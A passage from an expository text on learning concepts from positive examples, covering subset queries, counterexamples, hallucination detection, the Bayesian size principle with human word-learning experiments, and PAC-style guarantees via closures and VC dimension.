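Choosing such good examples requires a teacher who knows the target and understands the class. A learner that can ask questions can manage with less help. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defined several kinds of question, including the *subset query*, in which the learner names a hypothesis and the teacher says whether it lies inside the target. If it does not, the teacher also gives a counterexample, which is an item in the hypothesis but not in the target. The teacher may pick any such item, so a learning method has to work with whichever one it gets.

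An enumeration learner can avoid fixing on too broad a concept by making one query per guess. Each time it moves to a new hypothesis, it queries whether that hypothesis lies inside the target. If the answer is yes, it keeps the hypothesis until a positive example contradicts it. If the answer is no, it adds the counterexample to its data and moves on. The learner therefore needs at most one counterexample to rule out each overgeneral hypothesis ahead of the target, and it reaches a target at position z after at most z queries.

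Suppose the target is L₁₂, the list is in natural order and the first example is 12. If the teacher always gives the smallest counterexample, the answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the learner goes through L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄ and L₆ before it reaches L₁₂. A more helpful teacher answers 4 to the query about L₁ and 6 to the query about L₃, and the learner's next hypothesis is L₁₂. If the teacher says only "no", the learner still reaches L₁₂ after five answers, because each "no" rules out the current hypothesis.

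Questions about single items also work, though the learner may have to keep asking them forever. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, prove that a learner that can ask unlimited questions of this kind can identify any countable class. It can make its own labelled data by asking about 1, 2, 3 and so on. How long this takes depends on the target but not on the order of the teacher's examples. For L₆ in the natural order, the answers for 1 to 5 are enough.

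A *superset query*, which asks whether a guess contains the whole target, is much less useful than a subset query. A "no" comes with a member of the target that the guess lacks, which positive data would eventually show anyway. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) reports a general result by Lange and Zilles that a learner with positive data can do whatever a learner with superset queries can, but that subset queries make some further classes learnable.

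Learning from negative answers can also be very slow. Angluin considers the class of sets that contain exactly one binary string of length n. A single positive example reveals the target. A learner that has only subset queries may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them (1,048,575 for n = 20), because the teacher can answer a query about {x} with the counterexample x, which eliminates only that set.

### Few counterexamples, or short ones

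A teacher may not be able to produce an arbitrary counterexample on demand. In *On Learning Languages from Positive Data and a Limited Number of Short Counterexamples*, Jain and Kinber (2005) studied learners that see all the positive data and get a limited number of negative answers about their guesses. In some of their models, the teacher gives only short counterexamples, which are no larger than the largest example so far. Jain and Kinber consider this more realistic because a teacher can find a short counterexample reasonably quickly.

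Short counterexamples sometimes don't help the learner. One example is the class made up of the initial segments {1, …, n} and the set of all numbers, which no learner can identify from positive data. If the target is {1, …, n}, every number up to the largest example seen is a member, so no guess ever has a short counterexample. Without the size limit, the learner needs only one "no" answer. It asks whether the set of all numbers is contained in the target, and if the answer is "no", it guesses the segment that ends at the largest number seen.

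The size limit is an advantage for another of Jain and Kinber's classes. For each n, let C_n contain every number below n, and also n + 1. For example, C₅ is {1, 2, 3, 4, 6}. A learner can start by guessing "all numbers". Until 6 appears in the data, every number up to the largest example belongs to C₅, so the teacher has no short counterexample. When 6 appears, 5 becomes a short counterexample, and the teacher says "no". The learner then knows that the largest example is n + 1, so it changes its guess once, to C₅.

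If counterexamples can be of any size, no fixed number of changes is enough for this class. The teacher might answer the guess "all numbers" with a million, which reveals very little about n. To force many changes, the teacher keeps a long range of possible values of n and shows only numbers that are members for all of them. The learner must eventually make a new guess, or it would fail on the smallest n in the range. If the guess contains a number in the top quarter of the range or beyond, the teacher returns it as the counterexample and restricts n to the second quarter. Otherwise, the teacher restricts n to the top quarter, where every C_n has a member that the guess lacks. Either way, the guess is now wrong for every remaining n, and the teacher repeats the procedure on the smaller range. A longer starting range forces more changes.

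An enumeration learner can identify the class C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on without any negative answers if it lists the sets in increasing order of n. For this class, the short "no" only reduces how often the learner changes its guess. Jain and Kinber also construct a class that can be identified with one short "no" but not with any fixed number of unrestricted counterexamples, because a teacher can use them all up on early guesses that have no short counterexample.

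A learner that needs n smallest counterexamples can always succeed with 2n − 1 "no" answers that don't identify the wrong item, and some classes require that many. After one "no", the learner can ask about longer and longer initial parts of its guess until a second "no" shows where the smallest wrong item is. The last counterexample needs only one "no", because the smallest wrong item must be the smallest item of the guess that never appears in the positive data.

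In *Learning Languages from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, Jain and Kinber found that positive data with counterexamples sometimes can't replace full labelled data. This doesn't conflict with the repaired enumeration learner, because that learner has to be able to check whether an item belongs to a hypothesis, while Jain and Kinber also allow concepts whose members a program can list but for which no program can decide membership.

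### Signals weaker than a labelled non-member

A non-member may not help a learner that can't tell it is a non-member. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied data that come in pairs. Exactly one item in each pair belongs to the target, but the learner doesn't know which. Every member of the target appears in some pair.

No learner can use such pairs to distinguish L₂ from L₃. The teacher can pair each even number that is not a multiple of 3 with an odd multiple of 3, as in {2, 3}, and each multiple of 6 with a number that neither 2 nor 3 divides, as in {6, 1}. Every pair then contains exactly one even number and exactly one multiple of 3, so the data fit both targets. With positive data, a learner could tell the two apart as soon as 2 or 3 appeared. Li and colleagues prove that pairs are enough only if every concept has a tell-tale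 set and any two concepts, neither of which contains the other, share a member and together cover every item. L₂ and L₃ fail the last condition because neither contains 1.

Pairs do have an advantage when some of the data are wrong. Suppose the target omits exactly one number. If positive data may include one false example, the teacher can show every number regardless of the target, so the learner gets no information. But every correct pair contains the omitted number, so a learner can look for the number missing from the fewest pairs. This method succeeds despite any finite number of wrong pairs.

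One extra bit on each positive example can replace negative examples altogether. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification*, give every example one of two colours, depending on the target. For the multiples, one could colour k red in L_k and every other member blue. The number 6 is then red if the target is L₆ but blue if it is L₁, L₂ or L₃, so a red 6 rules out all three.

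Charikar and colleagues colour the items in any countable class of infinite concepts so that no coloured concept contains another. For each pair in which one concept properly contains the other, they choose an item from the narrower concept, larger than any chosen before, and colour it red in that concept and blue in the broader one. A concept's remaining items are all blue. An enumeration learner then succeeds whatever order it tests the concepts in, as it does with functions.

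Here the colours depend on the whole class. Charikar and colleagues prove that a single colouring of all infinite sets of numbers can work for every countable class, but that no such colouring with finitely many colours is explicit, in a standard technical sense. Either way, whoever colours the examples has to know the target.

### Detecting false outputs of a language model

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a fluent statement that is false. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether an algorithm could detect hallucination from examples of true statements alone. K is the set of all true statements, drawn from a known list of candidate sets, and G is the set of statements the model can produce. The detector sees the members of K one at a time and can check whether any statement is in G.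 After each example, it judges whether all of G is inside K. It succeeds if its verdicts are right from some step onwards, for every K in the list, every G and every order of examples.

The detector's task is in effect to answer a subset query about G without a teacher. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if the class is identifiable from positive data. If a learner can identify K, the detector searches a growing set of statements for one that is in G but outside the learner's current guess. Conversely, an enumeration learner can use a detector to correct its overgeneralisation. The learner gives the detector each consistent hypothesis as if it were a model's output, and guesses the first one that passes. The detector eventually rejects the overgeneral hypotheses, which the data alone could not rule out.

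A detector exists for the multiples of k, though Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly say that none does. Its existence follows from their own theorem, because {k} is a tell-tale set for L_k. The detector can calculate the greatest common divisor g of the examples and look for a member of G that is not a multiple of g. Suppose K is L₂ and the examples are 4, 8 and 2. If G is L₃, the detector finds the false output 3. If G is L₂, it wrongly flags 2 at first, but stops when 2 appears in the data and g falls from 4 to 2.

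The impossibility does hold for the class containing the set of all numbers and every set that omits exactly one number. If G contains every number, the detector must determine whether K omits one, and no finite set of positive examples can settle that.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that hallucination detection is possible for every countable class when the data are labelled. Their detector reports a hallucination if any statement labelled false is in G, and otherwise reports none. It ignores the true statements and the list of candidates, so it doesn't generalise from the labels. It works because the data eventually label every false statement, including any that the model can produce.

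Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback, which includes examples of bad answers. But people can label only finitely many statements, and the theorem doesn't establish how well a detector would do on the rest. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that new cases will arise and a trained detector can misclassify them, which moves the problem from the model to the detector.

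The framework also assumes that every statement is either true or false, the model answers no prompts, the training data contain no errors, and the detector has unlimited computing power and time. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make their negative result stronger, since detection should be harder in practice. For the same reason, they weaken the positive result. The detector also classifies the model as a whole, so a model counts as hallucinating whether it produces one false statement or millions. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying detectors that report only whether the density of false statements exceeds some threshold.

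The proof leaves open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether any detector can cope with wrong labels. The one in the proof can't. If someone mislabels a true statement as false and the model can produce that statement, the detector will report a hallucination forever, even if everything the model produces is true.

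## When the absence of examples counts as evidence

A learner that sees only positive examples can find evidence against an overgeneral guess if it knows how the teacher chooses them. Suppose a teacher draws strings at random and the first thousand all have even length. The hypothesis "all strings" is consistent with them, but if it were the target, odd-length strings would almost certainly have appeared. An enumeration learner can't use this evidence, and a probabilistic learner can use it only if its calculation accounts for how the strings were drawn.

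### Prior probability as a list

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis h a *prior probability*, P(h), before it receives any data. When it receives data X, it multiplies the prior by the *likelihood*, P(X | h), which is the probability of those data if h is the target. It then rescales the products so that they sum to 1 over all hypotheses, and the rescaled value for h is its *posterior probability*.

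The simplest likelihood is 1 if hypothesis h is consistent with the data and 0 if it is not. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) call inference with this likelihood "weak Bayes" in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. The data eliminate inconsistent hypotheses but don't change how the rest rank in probability, so the most probable hypothesis is always the consistent one with the highest prior.

A learner that guesses the most probable hypothesis is then an enumeration learner, and its list runs from the highest prior to the lowest, with some fixed rule for ties. Every hypothesis has a finite place in this list because the priors add up to 1, so at most 1/p hypotheses can have a prior of p or more. Conversely, a learner can reproduce any list by giving its hypotheses, in order, priors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

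The Bayesian learner therefore gets stuck in the same way. Suppose the class is the multiples of k and L₁ has a prior of 1/50. At most 50 hypotheses have a prior that high, so the learner identifies at most 50 targets.

Reporting the whole posterior instead of a single guess doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the priors of L₁, L₂, L₃ and L₆ are 0.30, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, and the target is L₆. Once 6 has appeared, only these four remain, with a total prior of 0.50. The posterior of L₆ is then 4% and that of L₁ is 60%, and neither changes however many multiples of 6 follow.

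### The size principle

Now suppose the learner knows that the teacher draws each example independently from the target, with every member equally likely. If h has |h| members, the probability of drawing any particular one is 1/|h|. For n examples, the likelihood is

P(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

if h is consistent with the data, and 0 otherwise. This is the *size principle*: smaller consistent hypotheses gain probability with each example.

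Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, used this likelihood to model how people learn concepts made up of numbers from 1 to 100. In one trial, the examples were 60, 80, 10 and 30.

| Hypothesis | Members | Probability of the four examples | Factor in favour of multiples of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Multiples of 5 | 20 | 1 in 160,000 | 16 |
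| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 625 |
| All numbers | 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

All four hypotheses are consistent with the examples. But if the target were all numbers, only one draw in ten would give a multiple of 10, and the chance of four in a row would be one in 10,000. So the absence of numbers like 7 and 45 counts against the broader hypotheses, even though nobody has labelled those numbers as non-members.

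The learner combines this evidence with its priors. For two consistent hypotheses h and g, the posterior odds are

P(h | X) / P(g | X) = P(h)/P(g) × (|g|/|h|)ⁿ.

The prior odds stay the same, while the other factor grows exponentially if h is smaller than g, so enough examples will outweigh any finite advantage an overgeneral hypothesis has in the prior. Suppose L₁ starts a million times as probable as L₆. Between 1 and 100, L₁ has 100 members and L₆ has 16, so each example multiplies the odds in favour of L₆ by 6.25. Seven examples give a factor of about 370,000 and eight give about 2.3 million, so L₆ overtakes L₁ at the eighth example.

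Hypotheses of similar size take more examples to separate. If L₃, which has 33 members, had the same million-to-one advantage, L₆ would need 20 examples to overtake it. The examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 favour the range from 16 to 23 over the range from 15 to 24 by a factor of only 2.4.

This learner is not conservative, because it drops L₁ even though no example has contradicted it. It can also guess too narrowly for a while. If the target is L₆, there is a one in sixteen chance that the first four examples are all multiples of 12, and L₁₂ then gains a factor of 16 over L₆. An example such as 18 will correct this.

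A teacher can't draw uniformly from an infinite set, but the principle still works if some numbers are likelier than others. Suppose the numbers 1, 2, 3, ... have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., and the teacher draws members of the target in proportion to their weights. The total weight of a concept replaces its size. L₁ has weight 1 and L₆ has weight 1/63, so each example multiplies the odds in favour of L₆ by 63.

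### Two-part descriptions

The same calculation works with lengths of descriptions. Taking logarithms, the most probable consistent hypothesis is the one with the smallest value of

−log₂ P(h) + n log₂ |h|.

The first part is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, in a code that gives more probable hypotheses shorter descriptions. The second is the number of bits needed to pick out the examples from the members of the hypothesis. In statistics, the *minimum description length* principle is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total.

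If L₆ has a prior disadvantage of a million to one against L₁, its description is about 19.9 bits longer. But picking one of 16 multiples of 6 takes 4 bits, while picking one of 100 numbers takes 6.64, so L₆ saves 2.64 bits on each example. It makes up the difference after eight examples, which save 21.2 bits, but not after seven, which save 18.5. A learner that lists the shortest hypotheses first counts only the length of each hypothesis, so it never penalises the broad one for the extra bits needed to specify each example.

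Counting only the second part, the bits needed to pick out the examples, would be just as bad, because it favours the smallest consistent hypothesis. For the examples 60, 80, 10 and 30, that hypothesis is the set of those four numbers. Picking out the examples takes 8 bits with this set and 13.3 with the multiples of 10. But specifying which four of the hundred numbers belong to the set takes another 21.9 bits, so the multiples of 10 still have the shorter total if describing them takes less than 16.6 bits.

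Xu and Tenenbaum likewise point out that if every possible set of items had the same prior, the best hypothesis would always be the set of examples already seen, and the learner would never generalise.

### Learning languages from random text

Some classes that no learner can identify from arbitrary positive data become learnable when the examples are drawn at random. One such class contains the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that omits exactly one of them. Suppose the teacher draws numbers from the target set with probabilities proportional to 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on, and the learner starts out treating "all numbers" as a thousand times as probable as "all except 7". Each example other than 7 multiplies the odds in favour of "all except 7" by 128/127, so that hypothesis becomes the more probable of the two after 881 examples without a 7. If the target really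 is all numbers, the chance that 881 examples contain no 7 is about one in a thousand.

In general, let T be the target and h any other hypothesis. If the examples come from T, the probability that the likelihood of h ever reaches c times that of T is at most 1/c. To overtake T, h needs a likelihood at least P(T)/P(h) times that of T, where P is the prior, so the chance of this ever happening is at most P(h)/P(T). These chances have a finite sum over all hypotheses, so with probability 1 only finitely many hypotheses ever overtake T. Each of those eventually falls below T and stays there, because T predicts the frequencies of the examples better. From some step onwards, the learner therefore guesses T.

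The argument requires that the hypotheses can be listed, that the prior gives the target a positive probability, and that each hypothesis has a known distribution of examples that differs from the others. It doesn't contradict Gold's theorem, because the learner may still fail on some sequences. Those sequences have total probability zero when the teacher draws examples at random, but a teacher who chooses the order could produce one.

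James Horning proved an early result of this kind in a 1969 thesis at Stanford. Horning studied probabilistic context-free grammars, which attach a probability to each rule and so determine how often each sentence occurs. A learner can identify such a grammar from random sentences, without negative examples, by weighing each grammar's prior probability against how well that grammar predicts the sample.

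*Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples* (Angluin, 1988) shows that a learner can identify the target with probability 1 if the possible distributions of examples come from a list that a program can calculate approximately. But if the learner has to succeed whatever the distribution, random examples make no more classes learnable than arbitrary ones do.

The class of sets that omit at most one number shows why. Suppose the teacher starts with a distribution that covers every number except 5. After some number of draws, the learner will very probably guess "all except 5". The teacher can then give 5 a probability so small that it would hardly ever appear in that many draws. The target is now the set of all numbers, but the learner will still probably guess "all except 5" after that many draws. The teacher repeats this with another number, choosing one already so rare that the change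 barely affects the earlier draws, and so on forever. The final distribution covers every number, yet the learner is probably wrong at infinitely many steps.

Chater and Vitányi (2007) studied a learner that predicts how a text will continue without having to name a grammar. It considers every source of text that a program could simulate, and gives more weight to sources with shorter programs. At each point in the text, it may give some probability to continuations the language doesn't allow. Over an endless text, the expected sum of these probabilities is at most 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source. Because this sum is finite, overgeneralisation tends to zero as the text goes on, although no program can carry out this learner's calculations exactly.

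### The number game

Tenenbaum tested whether people generalise as the size principle predicts. Eight people saw one or four examples of a number concept and rated how likely each of 30 other numbers was to belong to it. The instructions described the examples as random members of the concept.

After a single example, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After 60 alone, they rated 50 somewhat higher than 51, and 63 higher than 43. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they rated multiples of 10 close to 1 and other numbers close to 0. After 60, 52, 57 and 55, which fit no simple rule, they accepted nearby numbers, and their ratings fell below 0.5 about two or three numbers outside the range 52 to 60.

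Tenenbaum's model had 5,083 hypotheses, which were every range of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100 and a small group of mathematical concepts, such as primes and multiples of small numbers. It rated each number by adding up the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses that contained it. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that scored hypotheses only as consistent or not accounted for 74%, and one that always chose the smallest consistent hypothesis accounted for 47%. The consistency-only version did well after one example but didn't become more definite after four. The smallest-hypothesis version was much too narrow after one example.

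Eight people are a small sample, and a larger collection of human responses supports the size principle less strongly. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) used published responses to 255 sets of one to four examples and measured the mismatch between each model and people on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The full model scored 0.36 with equal prior weight on rules and ranges, and 0.30 with the weighting that fitted best. A version without the size principle scored 0.33, so the principle made little difference to the overall fit. This is partly expected, because the collection includes sets of one example, and differences in size have more effect as the number of examples grows.

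Bazigaran and Sohn also gave the 255 sets to o1-mini, an OpenAI language model, and asked it about every number from 1 to 100. Given a single example, it rarely accepted any other number, though it found rules when given several. The version of the Bayesian model that fitted it best ignored priors and chose the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which is the smallest consistent one. The worst-fitting version lacked the size principle. On this task, o1-mini therefore tended to generalise too little, the opposite of an enumeration learner stuck on a broad hypothesis.

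Newer models may behave differently. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 language models with people in *CogGym*, using 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning, some about concept learning. Larger and more recent models matched people's judgements better. But on the text-only experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while the answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. These figures are averages over many kinds of task, so they don't show whether newer models still generalise too little from a single number.

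### Learning a word from three examples

Someone who hears a Dalmatian called a *fep* can't tell whether the word means Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Hearing two more Dalmatians called feps rules out none of these meanings. But if *fep* meant any dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence for three randomly chosen feps all to be Dalmatians, so the size principle favours the narrower meaning.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this prediction with 22 adults and two groups of 36 children aged three to five. Participants learned made-up words for animals, vegetables and vehicles from one or three examples, then decided which other objects the words applied to. Adults saw photographs and children saw toys. The table gives the percentage of objects participants accepted, averaged over the three domains, with columns named after the Dalmatian example.

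| Participants | Examples | Dalmatians | Other dogs | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | One | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults | Three Dalmatians | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| First group of children | One | 85% | 31% | 3% |
| First group of children | Three Dalmatians | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| Second group of children | One, named three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Second group of children | Three of the same breed | 94% | 6% | 0% |

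Adults accepted 76% of other dogs after seeing one Dalmatian, but only 16% after seeing three. When the three examples were different kinds of dog, they accepted 91% of other dogs but only 4% of other animals.

The second group of children heard the new word three times in both conditions. Those who heard it three times for one object still generalised more broadly than those who heard it once for each of three objects. One would expect this if children treat a repeated name for one object as a single draw, but it is harder to explain if they only count how often a word and a kind of object occur together.

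Xu and Tenenbaum also compared their Bayesian model with the Subset Principle, which predicts adults' responses after three examples but is too narrow after one, when adults usually accept other dogs. The Bayesian model's predictions are uncertain at first and narrow as examples accumulate. These predictions correlated with the adults' responses at 0.89, and at 0.99 after Xu and Tenenbaum gave everyday categories such as dogs extra prior weight, which they chose to fit the data.

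### Attempts to replicate the effect

Spencer and colleagues (2011) questioned this explanation. Xu and Tenenbaum had shown adults the three examples together on the screen, which might have made it easier to notice what the examples had in common. When Spencer and colleagues showed the examples one at a time, for a second each, the effect disappeared or even reversed.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, traced the disagreement to another difference between the studies, the order of the trials. They ran 12 online experiments with 50 adults each, varying the timing, the trial order and two other details. When people saw the single examples before the sets of three, the effect was large with either timing, between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations. When the sets of three came first, it was close to zero for examples shown together and slightly reversed for examples shown one at a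 time.

Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three Dalmatians treated the later single one as a fourth example, and so interpreted it narrowly too. They acknowledge that this doesn't easily explain why the order mattered just as much when the single example had a different name from the earlier three. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) had compared separate groups of people and also found the effect whether the examples appeared together or in sequence.

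Timing does matter in a different way, according to Caplan's (2025) reanalysis of Lewis and Frank's data in *Word learning as category formation*. The reanalysis used only the trials people saw first, so earlier trials couldn't influence the results. People inferred narrower meanings from three examples than from one, but they also generalised more broadly when the examples appeared one at a time. The size principle predicts the effect of number but not of timing, since the likelihood is the same whether the examples appear together or one at a time.

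Caplan also points out that Spencer and colleagues found no significant change when they increased the number of sequential examples from three to six. If people calculated likelihoods and thought there were twice as many dogs as Dalmatians, the factor in favour of Dalmatians should have risen from 8 to 64. In Caplan's alternative model, the learner builds a meaning from the features it notices instead of comparing the probabilities of hypotheses. Features that several examples share become more prominent when the examples appear together. The experiments therefore support the prediction that several similar examples narrow a word's meaning, but not the stronger claim that people calculate likelihoods.

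### Examples that do not come from the target

The size principle depends on how the examples are chosen. Suppose someone draws numbers at random from 1 to 100, regardless of the target concept, and a teacher labels each one. The chance that the next number is 60 and is labelled "member" is 1/100 under every hypothesis that contains 60. A positive example therefore eliminates the hypotheses that exclude it but doesn't favour the smaller ones among the rest. Evidence against broad hypotheses then comes from the numbers labelled as non-members.

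A learner that applies the size principle to a biased sample can become too narrow. Suppose the target is L₆ but the source supplies only multiples of 12. After eight examples, the likelihood of L₁₂ is 256 times that of L₆, and this ratio doubles with every further example. Gold's definition of positive data guarantees that a number such as 18 will eventually appear and refute L₁₂. A real source may never supply such a number, and the learner will then become increasingly confident in a concept that leaves out half of the target.

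Teachers don't usually choose examples at random, but their choices can strengthen the inference from missing examples. A helpful teacher whose concept was "all numbers" would have little reason to show 60, 80, 10 and 30, and would be more likely to include a number like 7.

In another experiment, also published in 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people take the source of the examples into account. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word pointed out three similar objects that it applied to. In the other, the teacher pointed out one, and the learner tried to find two more. Children received a sticker if they got both right, so they had reason to pick objects that closely resembled the first. Both groups ended up with three similar examples, but the ones the learners chose were not random draws from the concept. As the Bayesian model predicts, adults and children generalised more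 broadly when they had chosen two of the examples themselves.

The original study had only 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated it in five experiments and found a smaller effect in the same direction overall. The first experiment, which analysed data from 195 adults, found a difference of 0.17 standard deviations that could easily have been due to chance. The difference for adults in the original study was 1.49 standard deviations. The first experiment was online and presented the teacher only as a line of text, which may have made the source of the examples less noticeable.

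Lewis and Frank also describe an experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) in which children saw an adult demonstrate one function of a toy, either as a knowledgeable teacher or apparently by accident. Children who had seen the teacher discovered fewer of the toy's other functions. They seem to have assumed that a teacher would have shown them anything else the toy could do.

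## Error guarantees from random positive samples

A learner that uses the size principle has to know how the teacher draws the examples. In the statistical model of learning from positive data, the learner doesn't know this, but its guess only has to be nearly right, with high probability, after a sample whose size is fixed in advance. An enumeration learner fails to meet this standard on some classes that it can identify in the limit.

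### The statistical model

Items are drawn from an unknown probability distribution D. The learner sees n independent draws from D restricted to the target. Its *error* is the probability that a new item, drawn from all of D, belongs to exactly one of the guess and the target. An item only in the guess is a false positive, and an item only in the target is a false negative.

A learner succeeds on a class if, for every error level ε and failure probability δ above zero, some sample size is large enough to keep its error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same sample size must work for every target in the class and every distribution that gives the target some probability. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study this model in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*. In identification in the limit, by contrast, the number of examples the learner needs can depend on the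 target and the order of the examples.

The version with labelled draws from the whole of D is called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Researchers usually credit it to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. But Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out that Valiant's learner was given only positive examples, though it could also ask whether particular items were members. Its guess could not include any non-members. Valiant left out negative examples because one may want to discuss how features are distributed among elephants without doing the same for non-elephants.

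Suppose the numbers from 1 to 100 are equally likely and the target is the multiples of 10. The hypothesis "all numbers" fits every positive sample, but it is wrong about 90 of the 100 numbers, so its error stays at 90% however many examples the learner sees. If non-members had 99.9% of the probability, its error would be 99.9%.

False negatives are much easier to control than false positives. If a hypothesis leaves out more than a fraction ε of the target's probability, each example has a chance of more than ε of contradicting it, so the probability that it stays consistent with n examples is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. A member that rarely appears in samples is also rare in the test, so leaving it out adds little error. False positives have no such limit, because non-members never appear in the sample, however common they are in the test.

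When random examples are labelled positive or negative, the sample limits both false positives and false negatives. Any rule that picks a consistent hypothesis then learns every learnable class, so an enumeration learner can try hypotheses in any order.

### The closure of a sample

The *closure* of a sample is the set of items that belong to every hypothesis consistent with the sample. The target is one of these hypotheses, so everything in the closure belongs to the target. If an item lies outside the closure, at least one consistent hypothesis leaves it out, so the learner can't be sure that the item belongs to the target.

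For the multiples of k, the closure is the divisor learner's guess, L_g, where g is the greatest common divisor of the examples.

The *closure learner* always guesses the closure, so it never makes a false positive, but its guess may not belong to the class. If the class contains only L₁, L₂ and L₃, all three are consistent with the example 6, and their intersection is L₆, which is not in the class. For the sets that omit exactly one number, the closure of any finite sample is the sample itself, because for every unseen number, some consistent concept omits it.

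### When the first consistent hypothesis is safe

An enumeration learner can succeed in the statistical model only if, for every finite sample that some target could produce, its first consistent hypothesis is the closure of that sample.

To prove this, suppose the condition fails for a finite set S, and let h be the first hypothesis that contains S. Every consistent hypothesis contains the closure of S, so h includes some item x outside the closure. By the definition of the closure, some concept L in the class contains S but not x. Let L be the target, and let D give x a probability of one half and divide the other half equally among the members of S.

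The learner now sees only members of S. As the sample grows, the probability that it has seen all of them approaches 1. Once it has seen them all, it always guesses h, which wrongly includes x, so its error is at least one half. More examples don't help, because they all come from S.

The list L₆, L₃, L₂, L₁ meets the condition. The learner guesses L₆ if 6 divides all the examples, L₃ if only 3 does, L₂ if only 2 does, and L₁ otherwise. In each case the guess is the closure, so the learner makes no false positives. At most three wrong hypotheses could leave out more than 5% of the target's probability, and each would be consistent with 80 random examples with probability at most 0.95⁸⁰. The chance that any of them is consistent with all 80 is therefore at most 3 × 0.95⁸⁰, which is below 5%. So 80 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution.

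Removing L₆ from this list makes the learner fail. With the list L₃, L₂, L₁, it guesses L₃ when given the example 6. Suppose the target is L₂ and D gives 3 and 6 a probability of one half each. The learner then sees only 6, so it keeps guessing L₃ and is wrong about 3, which has half the probability in the test. If L₂ and L₃ are swapped, the same problem arises when the target is L₃. Putting L₆ back solves it, even if L₆ is never the target.

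The shorter list still lets the learner identify all three concepts in the limit, because positive data for L₂ must eventually include 2, which rules out L₃. But in the statistical model, D can give 2 a probability of zero, and then the learner never sees the example that would correct it.

The closure condition is stricter than the rule of putting narrower concepts first. If the target concept A comes after a broader one, the learner settles on a concept broader than A. The closure lies inside A, so the condition fails. Every list that meets the condition therefore puts narrower concepts first.

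The converse is false. An enumeration learner identifies the sets that omit exactly one number, whatever order it lists them in. But if it lists them in increasing order of the omitted number, it guesses "all except 4" after seeing 1, 2 and 3. If the target is "all except 5" and D gives half its probability to 5 and the rest to 1, 2 and 3, the positive samples contain only 1, 2 and 3. Every guess then wrongly includes 5, so the learner's error never falls below one half.

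### VC dimension

Guessing the closure prevents false positives, but the learner may still leave out too much of the target. For example, if the hypotheses are the finite sets of numbers, listed by binary code, the first consistent one is always the set of numbers seen so far, which is also the closure. If the target has 1,000 equally likely members and the learner has seen 100 examples, it misses at least 90% of the members.

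Whether a class allows this kind of failure depends on its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a finite set of items if, for every subset, some concept in the class contains that subset and none of the set's other items. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. The class of all finite sets of numbers has infinite VC dimension because it shatters every finite set of numbers.

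The initial segments {1, …, n} have VC dimension 1. They shatter {3}, because {1, 2} leaves it out and {1, 2, 3} contains it. They don't shatter any pair, such as {3, 5}, because no segment contains the larger number without the smaller. If the segments are listed in increasing order, the enumeration learner guesses the one that ends at the largest example. This guess misses more than 5% of the target's probability only if no example comes from the top part of the target that carries that probability. The chance of this after 59 examples is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

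For a class of finite VC dimension d, a sample size proportional to

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

is enough to make every consistent hypothesis cover all but a fraction ε of the target's probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. Without finite VC dimension, no sample size works for every distribution, even with labels. An enumeration learner therefore succeeds in the statistical model exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and the first consistent hypothesis is always the closure.

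The closure learner doesn't need the closure to belong to the class, but its guesses then come from a larger class that contains all finite intersections of the original concepts. Mihály Geréb-Graus showed in 1989 that some learner succeeds from positive examples exactly when this larger class has finite VC dimension. For example, the class of sets that omit at most one number has VC dimension 1, since no set in it omits two numbers. Intersections of these sets can omit any finite set of numbers, so the larger class has infinite VC dimension and no learner succeeds from positive examples.

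### How fast the multiples can be learned

The class of sets of multiples passes the closure test but not the VC test. The closure of every sample is L_g, which belongs to the class, and the intersection of two sets of multiples is also a set of multiples. But the class shatters the set {15, 10, 6}.

| Chosen from 15, 10 and 6 | Concept that contains exactly these |
|---|---|
| 15, 10, 6 | L₁ |
| 15, 10 | L₅ |
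| 15, 6 | L₃ |
| 10, 6 | L₂ |
| 15 | L₁₅ |
| 10 | L₁₀ |
| 6 | L₆ |
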